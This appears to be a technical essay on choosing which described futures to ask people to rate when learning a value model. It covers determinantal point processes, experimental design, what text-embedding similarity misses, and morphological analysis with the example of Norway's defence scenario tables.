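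For the earlier table of 81 futures, suppose the designer describes each future by the same nine numbers as the additive value model, a baseline and two numbers for each dimension. The kernel then has rank 9, so the process can draw at most nine queries, which is also the fewest that can determine the model's nine unknowns. A set of nine that leaves out any level, as random choices often do, has a determinant of zero because the answers would give no information about that level.

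If the numbers treat all levels alike, the similarity of two futures has a simple form. The baseline contributes 1, each dimension on which they agree contributes 2, and each dimension on which they differ contributes −1. Dividing by nine, so that each future has similarity 1 to itself, gives

similarity = 1 − m/3

where m is the number of dimensions on which they differ. In the perfect cover from the previous section, any two of the nine queries differ on exactly three dimensions. Their similarity is therefore zero, all nine arrows are perpendicular, and the determinant is 1, the highest possible for arrows of length 1. Unlike farthest-first selection, greedy search finds a perfect cover from any starting future, because there is always another future whose arrow is perpendicular to all those chosen so far.

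This success depends on the kernel. If similarity instead shrinks by a constant factor for each dimension on which two futures differ, the kernel has rank 81 and allows more than nine queries. But the greedy search picks a second future that differs from the first on all four dimensions, as farthest-first does, so it also misses the perfect cover.

### The link to experimental design

Statisticians worked on the same problem long before machine learning took it up. Suppose that each rating y is a weighted sum of a future's features z, plus noise, and that the aim is to estimate the weights θ:

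y = z·θ + noise

The information matrix M is the sum of z zᵀ over the queries. A D-optimal design chooses the queries that maximize det(M), which minimizes the volume of the region of weights still plausible after the answers. Chen and colleagues point out that this is the same as maximizing the determinant of the kernel matrix of dot products.

det(M) and det(L_S) are equal only when there are as many queries as weights, a condition that Chen and colleagues leave out. With fewer queries, det(M) is zero whichever queries are chosen. Adding the identity matrix to both M and L_S makes their determinants equal for any number of queries, which amounts to assuming in advance that the weights are probably not very large. If the noise is normal and equally large for every rating, the uncertainty about the weights depends on which futures people rated but not on the ratings they gave, so there is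 nothing to gain from adapting later queries to earlier answers.

A common alternative is to pick one future as a starting point and change one dimension at a time, which gives the starting future and its eight neighbours. These nine queries also determine the nine unknowns, but their determinant is 1/729, so a DPP would draw the perfect cover 729 times as often as this set.

If values do add up, and each rating has random noise with a standard deviation of one point, the perfect cover lets the value model predict each of the 81 futures with a standard error of one point. With the one-at-a-time set, the model has to predict a future that differs from the starting point on all four dimensions by adding four ratings and subtracting the starting rating three times, which gives a standard error of √13, or about 3.6 points. There are 16 such futures, and an optimizer that searches all 81 for the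 highest score is likely to pick one with a score inflated by noise.

### Rare directions and missing ones

Chen and colleagues also ran a toy experiment on pools in which some features are rare. They generated 90 arrows in three-dimensional space, 40 near the x-axis, 40 near the y-axis and only 10 near the z-axis. They then compared the average reward under two policies, one that gave every arrow the same weight and one that used the weights that maximize the determinant of the weighted information matrix. They made this comparison for rewards that lie along one axis or equally along all three.

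By an approximate hand calculation, equal weights put 44% on each common direction and 11% on the rare one, while the determinant puts about a third on each direction.

| Reward lies along | Equal weights | Determinant-based weights |
|---|---|---|
| x-axis | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| y-axis | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| z-axis (rare) | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| all three equally | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The worst-case reward triples, while the reward in the two common directions falls by a quarter. The same weights have a similar effect on what a questionnaire designer can learn, which is closer to the designer's goal than average reward. For a fixed number of noisy ratings, raising z's share from 11% to 33% cuts the variance of the estimated z-weight by two thirds and raises the variance of the other two by a third. This is worthwhile if an optimizer might exploit whichever weight is least certain, but less so if people mostly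 care about x and y.

The rare direction was still one of the three that the kernel measured. If the kernel leaves out a dimension, a DPP can do worse than random choice. Suppose the pool contains a reversible and an irreversible version of each of the 81 futures, but the features don't include reversibility. The two versions have the same arrow and a similarity of 1, so any set containing both has a determinant of zero. Nine futures chosen at random from the 162 include both versions of some future about one time in five. A DPP never includes both, even though a difference between their ratings would be the clearest sign that something was missing from the list.

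### Learning rewards from batches of comparisons

Biyik and colleagues provide the most relevant test of DPPs for learning what people want. Their robot learns a person's preferences by asking which of two short movements the person likes better. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance from an obstacle, and the robot has to learn the weights. The robot asks ten questions at a time, because recalculating after every answer is slow and doesn't allow several people to answer at once.

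Each question has a vector ψ, the difference between the features of its two movements. The similarity of two questions depends on the distance between these vectors:

s_ij = e^(−‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖² / 2σ²)

The quality of a question is its expected information in bits, calculated with the formula given earlier for choosing informative questions. An exponent on the quality sets the balance between information and variety. The parameter σ sets how close two questions must be to count as similar, and is roughly the distance between neighbours when ten points are placed at random in the feature space. The method takes a pool of 500,000 random questions, keeps the 200 with the most expected information, and runs the greedy search on those. There are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to pick ten questions from 200, which is too many to try.

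The team compared six ways to pick the ten on five simulated tasks: a robot arm reaching for an object, a car in traffic, a device tossing an object into a basket, a lunar lander and a swimming robot. For each task they generated 100 sets of true weights and simulated a person who always answered in line with them. Each run had 60 questions, or 90 for the lunar lander. The score was the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights, tracked throughout the run.

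| Overall rank | Method | How it picks ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPP | greedy search for the largest determinant |
| 2 | Successive elimination | find the two most similar questions, delete the less informative one, repeat |
| 3 | Simulated annealing | time-limited search for the most joint information |
| 4 | Boundary medoids | k-medoids on the questions at the outer edge |
| 5 | Medoids | k-medoids on all 200 |
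| 6 | Top ten | the ten with the most individual information |

The DPP was significantly better than every other method on four of the five tasks. Successive elimination did best on the lunar lander, the task with the most features. It had also been the best method in the earlier Stanford study of robot preferences, so the DPP improved on a strong competitor. The DPP also clearly beat random questions. All six methods took about three to four seconds per question, compared with 36 to 146 seconds for a method that designed each question from scratch after every answer. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that the time comparison isn't quite fair, because the slower method searched all possible movements rather than a ready-made pool.

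The result is good evidence that variety matters among questions that are already informative. The 200 shortlisted questions were the top 0.04% of the pool, where near-copies are common, so taking the top ten did worst. The result is weaker evidence for variety alone, because the team didn't test a DPP that gave every question equal quality and so can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of expected information.

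No human answered a question chosen by the DPP. In the paper's study with ten people, each person answered 150 questions on two of the tasks, but successive elimination chose those questions. The simulated people's preferences were an exact weighted sum of three to six features, and the method was given those features. Two movements that differed only in some other respect would have a ψ of zero and no expected information, so the method would never select them for a question. The team measured how well the method recovered the weights, but not what happened when a robot optimized the learned reward.

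### A study with almost no gain

Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, used a k-DPP for a different purpose, predicting whether a language model's answer to a question is correct, and found little benefit. Their method keeps a reference set of earlier questions for which they have already marked the model's answers. For each new question, it finds the 20 most similar questions in the set and uses the share the model got right, along with other signals, to estimate the chance that the new answer is correct.

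A varied reference set should make it more likely that every new question has close neighbours. The team chose the set with a greedy search for the mode of a k-DPP, using similarities between embeddings, and compared this with choosing at random. The k-DPP gave a small improvement. They kept it mainly because they had to compute the embeddings anyway, so it added almost no work.

There are several possible reasons why Biyik and colleagues saw a clear gain and Mbacke and colleagues did not:

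- **The kernel had no quality term.** It rewarded unusual questions whether or not they were useful for predicting the model's mistakes.
- **Random choice was a stronger competitor.** New questions came from the same datasets as the reference set, so a random sample had the most neighbours where new questions were most common. A k-DPP moves some of them to the sparse edges. In the robot study, every batch came from a shortlist full of near-copies.
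- **There was little to gain.** The main measure was the chance that the method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. On 12 combinations of model and dataset, adding the neighbour data to the language model's own stated confidence raised this by at most 0.035. A better reference set could hardly have made a large difference.
- **Each answer was only useful locally.** A marked question about chemistry helps with similar questions about chemistry. In the robot study, an answer about speed improved the estimate of the speed weight, and so the predictions for every movement.

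The last reason is probably the most important for described futures. If the value model is a weighted sum of a few listed dimensions, each rating affects predictions for the whole table, and a set with a large determinant can be many times more informative than a poor one. If the pool has thousands of free-form texts and the model mostly predicts from the nearest rated ones, the confidence study is the closer comparison, and random choice may do almost as well on average. Neither study measured the largest error.

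## What distance between text embeddings does and does not capture

k-center and DPPs are only as good as the measure of similarity they use. For free-form texts, that is usually the distance between embeddings, which a program can calculate in seconds without anyone listing a dimension.

### From a story to a vector

An embedding model splits a story into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. It then adjusts each list to fit the surrounding text. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) gives the example of "bank", which gets different lists in "river bank" and "bank account". Many models then average the lists into a single vector, however long the story is.

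The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the dot product and ‖u‖ is the length of u. If each story's embedding had only two numbers, the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a dot product of 24 and lengths of 5, so their cosine similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. The distance between two vectors of length 1 is √(2 − 2cos), where cos is their cosine similarity, so these two embeddings would be about 0.28 apart after scaling to length 1.

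*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that the kind of similarity a model learns depends entirely on its training. Developers usually train embedding models for jobs such as search and grouping documents, not for predicting which futures people would judge differently. Models also cut off text beyond a maximum length, so the last paragraph of a long story may have no effect on its vector.

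### Topic, length and wording

Embeddings capture topic well. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) analyses an idealized case in which every document is a mixture of topics. Each topic then has a centre in the embedding space, and a document's position among the centres reflects its mixture. Two stories about the same topics in the same proportions would have nearly the same embedding, even if they said different things about those topics.

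In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) tested whether the variety that text embeddings measure in training data helps models on unfamiliar tests. They generated one set of mathematics problems with many patterns of reasoning but few topics and styles, and another with many topics and styles but few patterns of reasoning. In samples of 10,000 problems, the set with varied topics scored slightly higher on an embedding-based measure of diversity (24.5 against 22.0). But models trained on the set with varied reasoning scored 54.8 on unfamiliar tests, against 38.2 for models trained on the other set.

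Length also affects similarity. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to between 10 and 150 words. With BGE, a widely used embedding model, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150. With another model, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. A method that selects for variety may therefore favour short texts in a pool of mixed lengths, so it is sensible to write all the described futures to the same length. The cutoff for "too similar" also needs to be set separately for each model, because the similarity of random pairs of comments averaged 0.520 under BGE and 0.111 under mpnet.

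Wording is a problem because people usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but restate it by changing most of the words. In texts collected for *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), a typical reversal shared 72% of its words with the original, and a typical full restatement shared 6%. Frias then wrote 80 pairs in which agreement and wording varied separately, and tested nine embedding setups on them. All nine gave closely worded pairs a higher similarity than loosely worded pairs at least 97.5% of the time. They gave pairs that agreed a higher similarity than pairs that disagreed between 44% and 81.5% of the time, where 50% is chance. The best two setups did better on complete reversals, ranking a paraphrase above an equally closely worded reversal 79% to 90% of the time.

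The nearest thing to a test on described futures uses plot summaries. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two short summaries was more like a third in its events, outcome and themes. A small standard embedding model agreed with people 58.5% of the time, and the best of the 27 embedding systems entered reached 72%. The team deliberately chose hard cases, on which two language models had disagreed, and estimates that a single human annotator would be right only about 78% of the time. The best system was therefore not far behind an individual person, but a designer who used the small model would do only slightly better than chance on such cases.

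### One altered fact

In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) tested whether embeddings reflect a single change of meaning. They took English sentences with translations in 200 languages and made one edit to the English. The edit negated a verb, swapped who did what to whom, or replaced a word with its opposite or with a more general one ("bird" for "penguin"). An embedding model passed if it placed the translation closer to the original sentence than to the edited one. Random guessing would pass 50% of the time.

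| Embedding model | Negation | Roles swapped | Opposite word | More general word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5-large-instruct | 94.5% | 88.2% | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| LaBSE | 89.6% | 90.3% | 88.4% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 88.0% | 82.1% | 83.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 71.5% | 68.2% | 68.2% | 70.4% |

Including many languages with little training data lowers the averages. A described future is at least a paragraph long, and on two other collections of texts, accuracy was about 15% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, even though the edit still changed only one sentence.

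Other tests give less favourable results. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) inserted either "not" or a harmless article such as "the" at random places in sentences. With one Dutch model, "not" moved the vector of a short phrase much further than an article did, but with an older model, FastText, the article moved it further. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grants had a similarity of 0.98 to its negation, but 0.96 to a version that changed "may be available" to "may very well be available". Changed names or attributes may be harder to detect than negation, since *Invariant Atoms* (2026) reports that language models' internal representations separate negation from rewording more clearly than they separate these changes.

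An embedding can pass the ranking test and still barely move. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, changed one number in passages written like government documents, for example by raising a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000. Over 174 such pairs, the average similarity between the original and altered passages was 0.9989 with one model and 0.9979 with another. Averaging explains most of this. If an edit changes t of a text's n tokens, and no token's vector moves by more than B, then

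distance moved by the average ≤ (t / n) × B

so changing one token in a 300-token story moves the average by at most a three-hundredth of B. Strictly, the formula assumes that the other tokens' vectors stay where they are, whereas in modern models they shift a little too.

Text embeddings also struggle to separate sentences that use the same words in swapped roles. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev, Baral and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to the use of a single vector for each sentence. For search to work, that vector has to stay close to the vectors of the sentence's main words, which pushes it towards their sum. The sum is the same whatever the word order, so "the dog bit the man" ends up close to "the man bit the dog".

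### How diversity selection discards the revealing pair

The designer of the 81 futures now writes each one twice. One version includes the sentence "Voters can repeal this arrangement at any election," and the other says "Voters can never repeal this arrangement." The rest of the page is the same, and the two versions have a similarity of 0.998, in line with Patil's averages. The pool now has 162 texts, and the designer can still ask only nine questions.

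The distance between the two versions of a future is √(2 × 0.002), or about 0.06. If different futures are all further apart than this, farthest-first selection takes one version of every future before it takes a second version of any, so the first matched pair appears at the 82nd query.

A DPP is no better, because adding the second version to a set that already contains the first multiplies the set's determinant by at most 1 − 0.998², or 0.004. If the designer wanted only two queries, the DPP would be about 190 times as likely to select a given pair of futures with a similarity of 0.5 as to select the matched pair.

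The nine chosen texts will probably include both reversible and irreversible futures, but these futures also differ in other ways, such as who decides and how people share wealth. A low rating for an irreversible future could be due to any of these differences. A matched pair of texts that differ only in reversibility would isolate its effect.

Suppose people would rate the reversible version 8 out of 10 and the irreversible version 3. The two are only 0.06 apart, so values change by about 80 points per unit of distance. With a covering radius of 0.5, the smallest error that any value model could guarantee is 40 points on a ten-point scale, so covering the pool guarantees nothing. It would also be hard for a value model that takes embeddings as input to score the two versions differently, even if the designer asked about both.

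The pair may not even reach selection, because designers often delete near-duplicates from the pool first. Frias tested a standard redundancy filter, which drops a text if its similarity to another exceeds 0.95. Between 20% and 90% of the time, depending on the embedding model, the filter dropped the text that disagreed with the original.

### Writing new texts to increase variety

Selection cannot add variety that the pool lacks, and pools written by language models tend to be repetitive. Amballa, Saidutta and colleagues (2025), in *VOYAGER*, use determinants to guide the writing itself:

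1. A language model writes ten texts from a prompt, such as a request for a film plot.
2. For each text, the program calculates how much it would increase the determinant of a small reference set of earlier texts. It keeps the text if the increase is above a threshold.
3. A k-DPP cuts the reference set back to ten texts.
4. The language model reads the rejected texts, suggests how to change the prompt, and rewrites it. A k-DPP picks up to three prompts for the next round.

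The similarity measure weights embeddings at 70% and shared words at 30%. The team generated 500 texts for each of six tasks and calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct texts a set effectively contains.

| Method | Film plots | School mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Prompt that asks for diversity | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| k-DPP selection from a larger ordinary pool | 4.6 | 3.5 |
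| List subtopics first, then write one text for each | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| VOYAGER | 8.3 | 18.8 |

The Vendi score also depends on similarities between texts, so a method that maximizes a determinant should do well on it. Two other tests are more independent. Three people rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Pairs of mathematics questions averaged 1.56 with the ordinary prompt and 3.72 with VOYAGER. In the second test, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 45.7% of a standard set of school problems after training on 1,000 VOYAGER questions and 35.7% after training on 1,000 ordinary ones, with GPT-4 supplying the training answers in both cases.

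VOYAGER had a small advantage over listing subtopics first on film plots, the task most like described futures, and it needed 695 calls to the language model, compared with 550. Selecting from a larger ordinary pool achieved little, so a designer with a repetitive pool will gain more from better writing than from a better selection algorithm.

VOYAGER does not help with reversibility, however. Amballa and colleagues note that it needs an embedding model that can tell texts apart. If the reference set contained a reversible future and the language model wrote an irreversible version of it, step 2 would reject the new version as a near-copy, and step 4 would change the prompt to steer the model away from similar texts.

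### Distances that reflect what people care about

One remedy is to train the embedding on human judgements of which of two futures is more like a third. This takes many judgements, because people often disagree. On the plot summaries, agreement between annotators was 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Similarity is also not quite the right thing to ask about, since two futures can have nearly the same story and differ enormously in value. Training on ratings of value would avoid this problem, but the designer needs the distance before collecting any ratings.

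Training an embedding model on a particular kind of edit requires fewer resources. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes embedding models on examples, written by a language model, that contrast plain statements with negated and hedged ones. Ralev and colleagues trained four models on sentences with negations, swapped roles and reversed spatial relations. The models became better at separating negated sentences and reversed spatial relations, but improved less clearly on swapped roles. Their performance on ordinary search fell by 8% to 9% for three of the models and 40% for the fourth. This approach requires the designer to know in advance which kinds of edit matter.

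Another option is to extract the important facts and compare those instead of the full text. The winning embedding system in the plot-summary competition did this by having a language model summarize the course of events and embedding only the summary. For described futures, a language model could fill in a form for each text, with entries such as who decides and whether people can reverse the arrangement. The two versions of a future would then differ in one entry, just as they would in a table, but only if whoever designed the form had included reversibility.

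Distance between texts can also be measured by how a model responds to them. Jung and colleagues calculate how training on each example would change the parameters of a small language model, and treat two examples as similar if they would change the parameters in the same direction. They trained over 300 models on datasets of varying diversity. In mathematics, the rank correlation between a dataset's diversity and performance on unfamiliar tests was 0.90 with this measure and 0.75 with embeddings. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.84.

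This method needs an answer as well as a question for each example, and the designer has no ratings yet. A simpler version would have a capable language model rate every future and give its reasons, then count two futures as far apart if the ratings or reasons differ. The model would probably react to "never repeal" without being told to look for reversibility. However, the designer would have to assume that the model reacts to the same things as people, which is partly what the questionnaire is meant to test.

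### Asking about near-identical pairs on purpose

The most direct remedy is to choose some of the queries without using distance. The designer takes a future already in the questionnaire, changes one fact and asks about both versions. In the example, respondents already rate nine futures. Asking them to rate a tenth, identical to one of the nine except that it is irreversible, gives an estimate of the effect of reversibility. If each rating has random noise with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A five-point effect would therefore show fairly clearly in a single respondent's answers, but detecting a one-point effect would require averaging over many respondents.

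The designer can change facts without knowing which one matters. Michail and colleagues automated this for their test. Their program converts a sentence into a diagram of who does what to whom, alters one element and turns the diagram back into English. Another model checks that the meaning has changed. For a paragraph, the program tries one sentence after another until an edit passes. The team inspected 200 edited sentences from its main collection and found them all valid, but swapping roles sometimes produced nonsense, so a person should read the results before respondents do. Applying four kinds of edit to each sentence of a 20-sentence story produces up to 80 near-identical versions. That is far too many to ask about, but asking about a random few could reveal a fact that matters more than the designer expected.

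These edits can only change what a text states. The original 81 descriptions don't mention reversibility, so they contain no sentence about it to negate, and the pair exists only if someone thinks to add such a sentence.

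## Morphological analysis as a table of possible futures

Morphological analysis starts before any texts are written, whereas distances between texts help only afterwards. It begins with a scenario table, which practitioners call a morphological field. The table of 81 futures is a small field. Larger ones usually give each dimension its own column, with the levels listed underneath.

### From energy conversion to bomb shelters

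Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss-American astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, devised morphological analysis. Álvarez and Ritchey (2015), in *Applications of General Morphological Analysis*, date it to the late 1940s. But Ritchey (1998), in *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis*, says Zwicky promoted it from the early 1930s until his death in 1974. Zwicky called it "totality research" because he wanted to derive every solution to a problem, not just the few that come to mind.

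When Zwicky was looking for new kinds of engine, for example, he listed the forms of energy along both axes of a table to find every possible conversion. Ritchey extends the example to three stages (source, transmission and storage), so five forms of energy give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 chains. Kinetic to electrical to chemical is a hydroelectric plant charging a battery, and chemical to thermal to kinetic is a combustion engine spinning a flywheel.

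Zwicky examined every combination. This is feasible for 125 combinations, but Ritchey's colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Establishment had more than 100,000 in a ten-dimension table about what to do with Sweden's bomb shelters after the Cold War. Russell Rhyne in California and Ute von Reibnitz in Switzerland had independently solved this problem by judging pairs of levels instead of whole combinations. Ritchey calls this cross-consistency assessment, and his agency wrote software to keep track of the judgments. In a six-dimension part of the bomb-shelter table, the assessment left 45 of the 2,304 combinations.

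### Building the table

In its computer-aided form, the method has five steps:

1. State the problem precisely.
2. Choose the dimensions.
3. List the levels of each dimension, so that they cover every possibility and don't overlap.
4. Form every combination of one level per dimension.
5. Judge whether each pair of levels from different dimensions can exist together, and discard every combination that contains an incompatible pair.

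Groups rarely get through these steps in a single pass. When they try to judge the pairs, they often find that a level is too vague to judge, and they go back and rewrite it.

A standard shortcut for covering every possibility in step 3 is to add a level such as "none of the above" when the listed levels don't suffice, as Ritchey (2015) recommends in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*. This makes the list formally complete, but it is less useful for a questionnaire, because nobody can picture or rate a future in which the decision-maker is "none of the above".

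Keeping the levels of a dimension from overlapping is also difficult. For example, elected assemblies could set the budget while automated systems run the hospitals. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, notes that most tables for policy problems include some dimensions on which several levels can hold at once. If the 81-future table allowed any mixture of levels on every dimension, each dimension would have seven options instead of three, and there would be 2,401 futures. A level such as "mixed", which the table has for human contact, keeps the number down but groups very different mixtures together.

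One of the usual rules for simplifying a table is unsuitable for studying values. Ritchey suggests merging two neighbouring levels if the group judges them the same way in every pair, because the distinction then doesn't affect which combinations are ruled out. But people might feel very differently about "equal shares" and "a guaranteed minimum" even if both are compatible with the same levels elsewhere in the table.

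### Grounds for excluding a pair

Ritchey distinguishes logical, empirical and normative grounds for exclusion. A logical exclusion removes a contradiction in terms. In the bomb-shelter study, for example, building shelters only in the largest cities contradicted giving everybody the same quality of shelter.

An empirical exclusion depends on what people know about the world. In a Japanese study of disaster planning, earthquakes were incompatible with any strategy of preventing the hazard itself, because nobody can yet prevent an earthquake. In a table about the distant future, a group may therefore exclude something that later becomes possible.

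A normative exclusion removes a pair that is possible but, in the group's view, undesirable. Swedish fire chiefs, for example, ruled out giving expensive specialist equipment to crews without the training to use it. This makes sense for a rescue service choosing its own policy, but it defeats the purpose of a questionnaire about which futures people would welcome, because the designer would be answering for the respondents. If people would hate a future in which automated systems take the decisions and markets alone determine who gets what, the value model needs ratings that show this. Ritchey advises using normative exclusions with care and labelling them clearly, but for this purpose it would be better not to use them at all.

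### What 54 judgements can settle

If dimension i has vᵢ levels, then

combinations = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

pairs to judge = sum of vᵢ × vⱼ over every two dimensions i and j

In the 81-future table, there are six ways to choose two of the four dimensions, and nine pairs of levels for each. The designer therefore makes 54 judgements instead of 81, which is a modest saving. It grows quickly as the table gets larger:

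| Dimensions, with three levels each | Combinations | Pairs to judge | Removed by one excluded pair | Left if each pair has a one-in-nine chance of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 54 | 9 | 49% |
| 6 | 729 | 135 | 81 | 17% |
| 8 | 6,561 | 252 | 729 | 4% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 405 | 6,561 | 0.5% |

An excluded pair of levels removes every future that contains both. In the 81-future table, the other two dimensions have three levels each, so one excluded pair removes 3 × 3 = 9 futures. If the designer decides that elected assemblies could not keep up with fast change, 72 futures remain. The designer might also decide that fast change is incompatible with contact mostly in person. That pair also occurs in nine futures, but the first exclusion already removed the three with elected assemblies, so the second removes only six more, leaving 66.

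The last column of the table shows why judging pairs usually removes most combinations. A combination of ten levels contains 45 pairs, and rejecting any one of them removes the whole combination. Even if the group rejects only one pair in nine, almost no combinations remain.

Ritchey reports that a typical table shrinks by 90% or even 99%. Much of that is probably due to the number of dimensions, so a large reduction does not by itself show that the group judged well. He adds in his 2015 paper that tables about long-term futures often keep far more of their combinations, because it is hard to rule out much with confidence so far ahead. For example, a 90% reduction would leave eight of the 81 futures, but hardly any of the 54 pairs are clearly impossible.

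Each of the nine queries in the perfect cover contains six pairs of levels, and together they contain each of the 54 pairs exactly once. Excluding any single pair therefore makes exactly one query unusable, and any replacement makes the set less evenly spread.

### Contradictions among three levels

Kempf (2015) points out in *Visualizing General Morphological Analysis via Multidimensional Scaling* that judging pairs relies on the assumption that most inconsistent combinations contain an inconsistent pair. His example is a table for planning a holiday, with six dimensions, 16,200 combinations and 397 pairs. Three of its levels are consistent in pairs but not all together: a stay of at least a week, an all-inclusive hotel, and a price of less than €500. A week away can cost less than €500 if the travellers camp, a night or two in an all-inclusive hotel can also cost less than €500, and plenty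 of people spend a week in such a hotel.

Judging every set of three levels would catch this, but the holiday table has 2,685 of them. The 81-future table has 108, so it would be quicker to read all 81 combinations. Kempf proposes judging only selected triples. In *Scenarioklasser for forsvarsplanlegging*, a Norwegian report on scenarios for defence planning, Johansen (2022) recommends critically examining each surviving combination as a whole. For described futures, someone trying to write a coherent page about the combination would probably notice the problem anyway.

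### A table of every threat to Norway

Norwegian defence planners have used a morphological field since 2006, so theirs is a rare case of a table that later events have tested. According to Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, the Norwegian Chief of Defence wanted a set of scenarios for a defence review, and a small group of experts set out to describe the security challenges that Norway might face from abroad. They asked who could threaten the country, what that actor might want, how it might pursue that aim and what resources it would need, and these four questions became the field's dimensions. For each dimension, the group set the most extreme levels first and then filled in the ones between.

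| Actor | Goal | Method | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Regime change | Military control of the whole country | Large-scale military force |
| Network | Political concessions | Military control of part of the country | Limited military force |
| Business enterprise | Military exercises or intelligence gathering | Denying access to an area | Large-scale non-military force |
| Individual(s) | Economic gain | Symbolic use of force | Limited non-military force |
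| | | Peacetime operations | Economic sanctions |
| | | Attack on infrastructure or population | Other means |
| | | Economic force | |
| | | Criminality | |

There are 4 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 768 combinations and 176 pairs. The most surprising exclusion was a state taking military control of the whole country. The group considered Russia the only state that might try, and judged that it lacked the capacity because it would need time to build up its forces and Norway and NATO could respond. No other type of actor could do it either, so the level disappeared from the table. Regime change disappeared too, because the group thought it required control of the whole country. At least one of these two levels appears in 264 of the 768 combinations.

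Only 12 combinations survived, a reduction of more than 98%. The group sorted them into six scenario classes, from which planners could then develop specific scenarios:

| Scenario class | Surviving combinations | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic attack | 1 | A state uses large-scale military force to seize part of the country and extract concessions |
| Limited attack | 3 | A state seeks concessions with limited military force, by seizing territory, denying access to an area, or attacking infrastructure or people |
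| Coercive diplomacy | 2 | A state seeks concessions through a show of force or economic sanctions |
| Terrorist attack | 3 | A network or individuals attack infrastructure or people to win political concessions |
| Criminality | 2 | A business or individuals break the law for economic gain |
| Military peacetime operations | 1 | A state's forces hold exercises or gather intelligence |

The outcome depends heavily on individual judgements. Johansen notes that changing any pair could change the result, and recommends testing alternatives.

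### Exhaustive given the dimensions

Johansen writes that the scenario set "encompasses all external security challenges to Norway". In one sense this is easy to achieve, because any event falls somewhere in the table if the levels of every dimension cover all possibilities. A table with a single dimension, whose levels are "involves soldiers" and "does not involve soldiers", would cover every threat to Norway, but it would be useless for planning because the events within each level would have almost nothing else in common.

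The 768 combinations are therefore exhaustive for the four dimensions if each list of levels is complete, and the 12 survivors are exhaustive only if every exclusion was also correct. Even then, they may not cover everything that can happen in every respect that matters. The same applies to the table of 81 futures. An irreversible future has a place in the table, since it has some way of taking decisions, some way of sharing wealth and so on, but it shares that place with the reversible version.

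Johansen largely accepts this. He writes that there are infinitely many ways to break the problem into dimensions, and that nobody can be certain that the table covers every scenario.

His later report compares the table with what happened next. Russia's attack on Georgia in 2008 matched strategic attack, since a state used large forces to seize territory and impose a political outcome. The terrorist attacks in Norway on 22 July 2011, in which one man bombed government offices and shot people at a youth camp, also matched a surviving combination. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 was much harder to place because there was no open fighting and it was unclear at first who was acting, what they wanted and whether the men in uniform were regular soldiers. Johansen also found no obvious place for online campaigns to influence foreign votes, such as those of 2016.

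With hindsight, the table's nearest entry for Crimea is a state using limited military force to control part of a country. An open attack by troops in marked uniforms belongs in the same entry, although it calls for a very different response. Crimea differed from such an attack because Russia hid its role, and the table had no dimension for concealment.

### Revising the table

Practitioners reply that a table is never final. Ritchey describes the method as a cycle of taking a problem apart and putting it back together, and Johansen compares it with science, where new evidence can challenge any result. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment reviewed its scenarios in 2014, 2018 and 2022. The 2014 review, completed before the seizure of Crimea, did not change the table. The 2018 review changed the table and added a class called "subversion". Johansen later criticized this class because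 it was defined by what an attacker hoped to achieve, and almost any action could belong to it.

In the 2022 revision, Johansen kept the four dimensions and rewrote the levels. The new table has two types of actor, three goals, nine methods and six means, giving 324 combinations and 135 pairs. This time 32 combinations remained, and he grouped them into nine classes. The new classes include influence operations and unconventional warfare, in which a state uses forces that are hard to trace to it.

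The revised table covers more kinds of event, partly because it is less specific. One of the three attacker goals it lists is "obtain other gain", which includes anything from raw materials to prestige. This goal appears in 23 of the 32 surviving combinations, so most combinations don't specify what the attacker wants.

Johansen also considered adding a dimension for whether an operation is open or covert. He decided that it would add too little information to justify the complexity, and that a new level under means, "irregular forces", could make the distinction. A fifth dimension with two levels would have doubled the number of combinations to 648 and added 40 pairs to judge. Without that dimension, the table separates covert soldiers from open ones, but official and unacknowledged sanctions share a level.

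The number of dimensions also has a practical limit, which Johansen puts at roughly six to eight. Zwicky sometimes used 40 or more, but a group that has to discuss every pair cannot do that. Seven dimensions with six levels each give 279,936 combinations and 756 pairs. At two minutes per pair, the discussion would take about 25 hours. Societies can differ in far more than seven important ways, so a designer working within this limit will have to knowingly leave out some dimensions, in addition to those nobody thought of.

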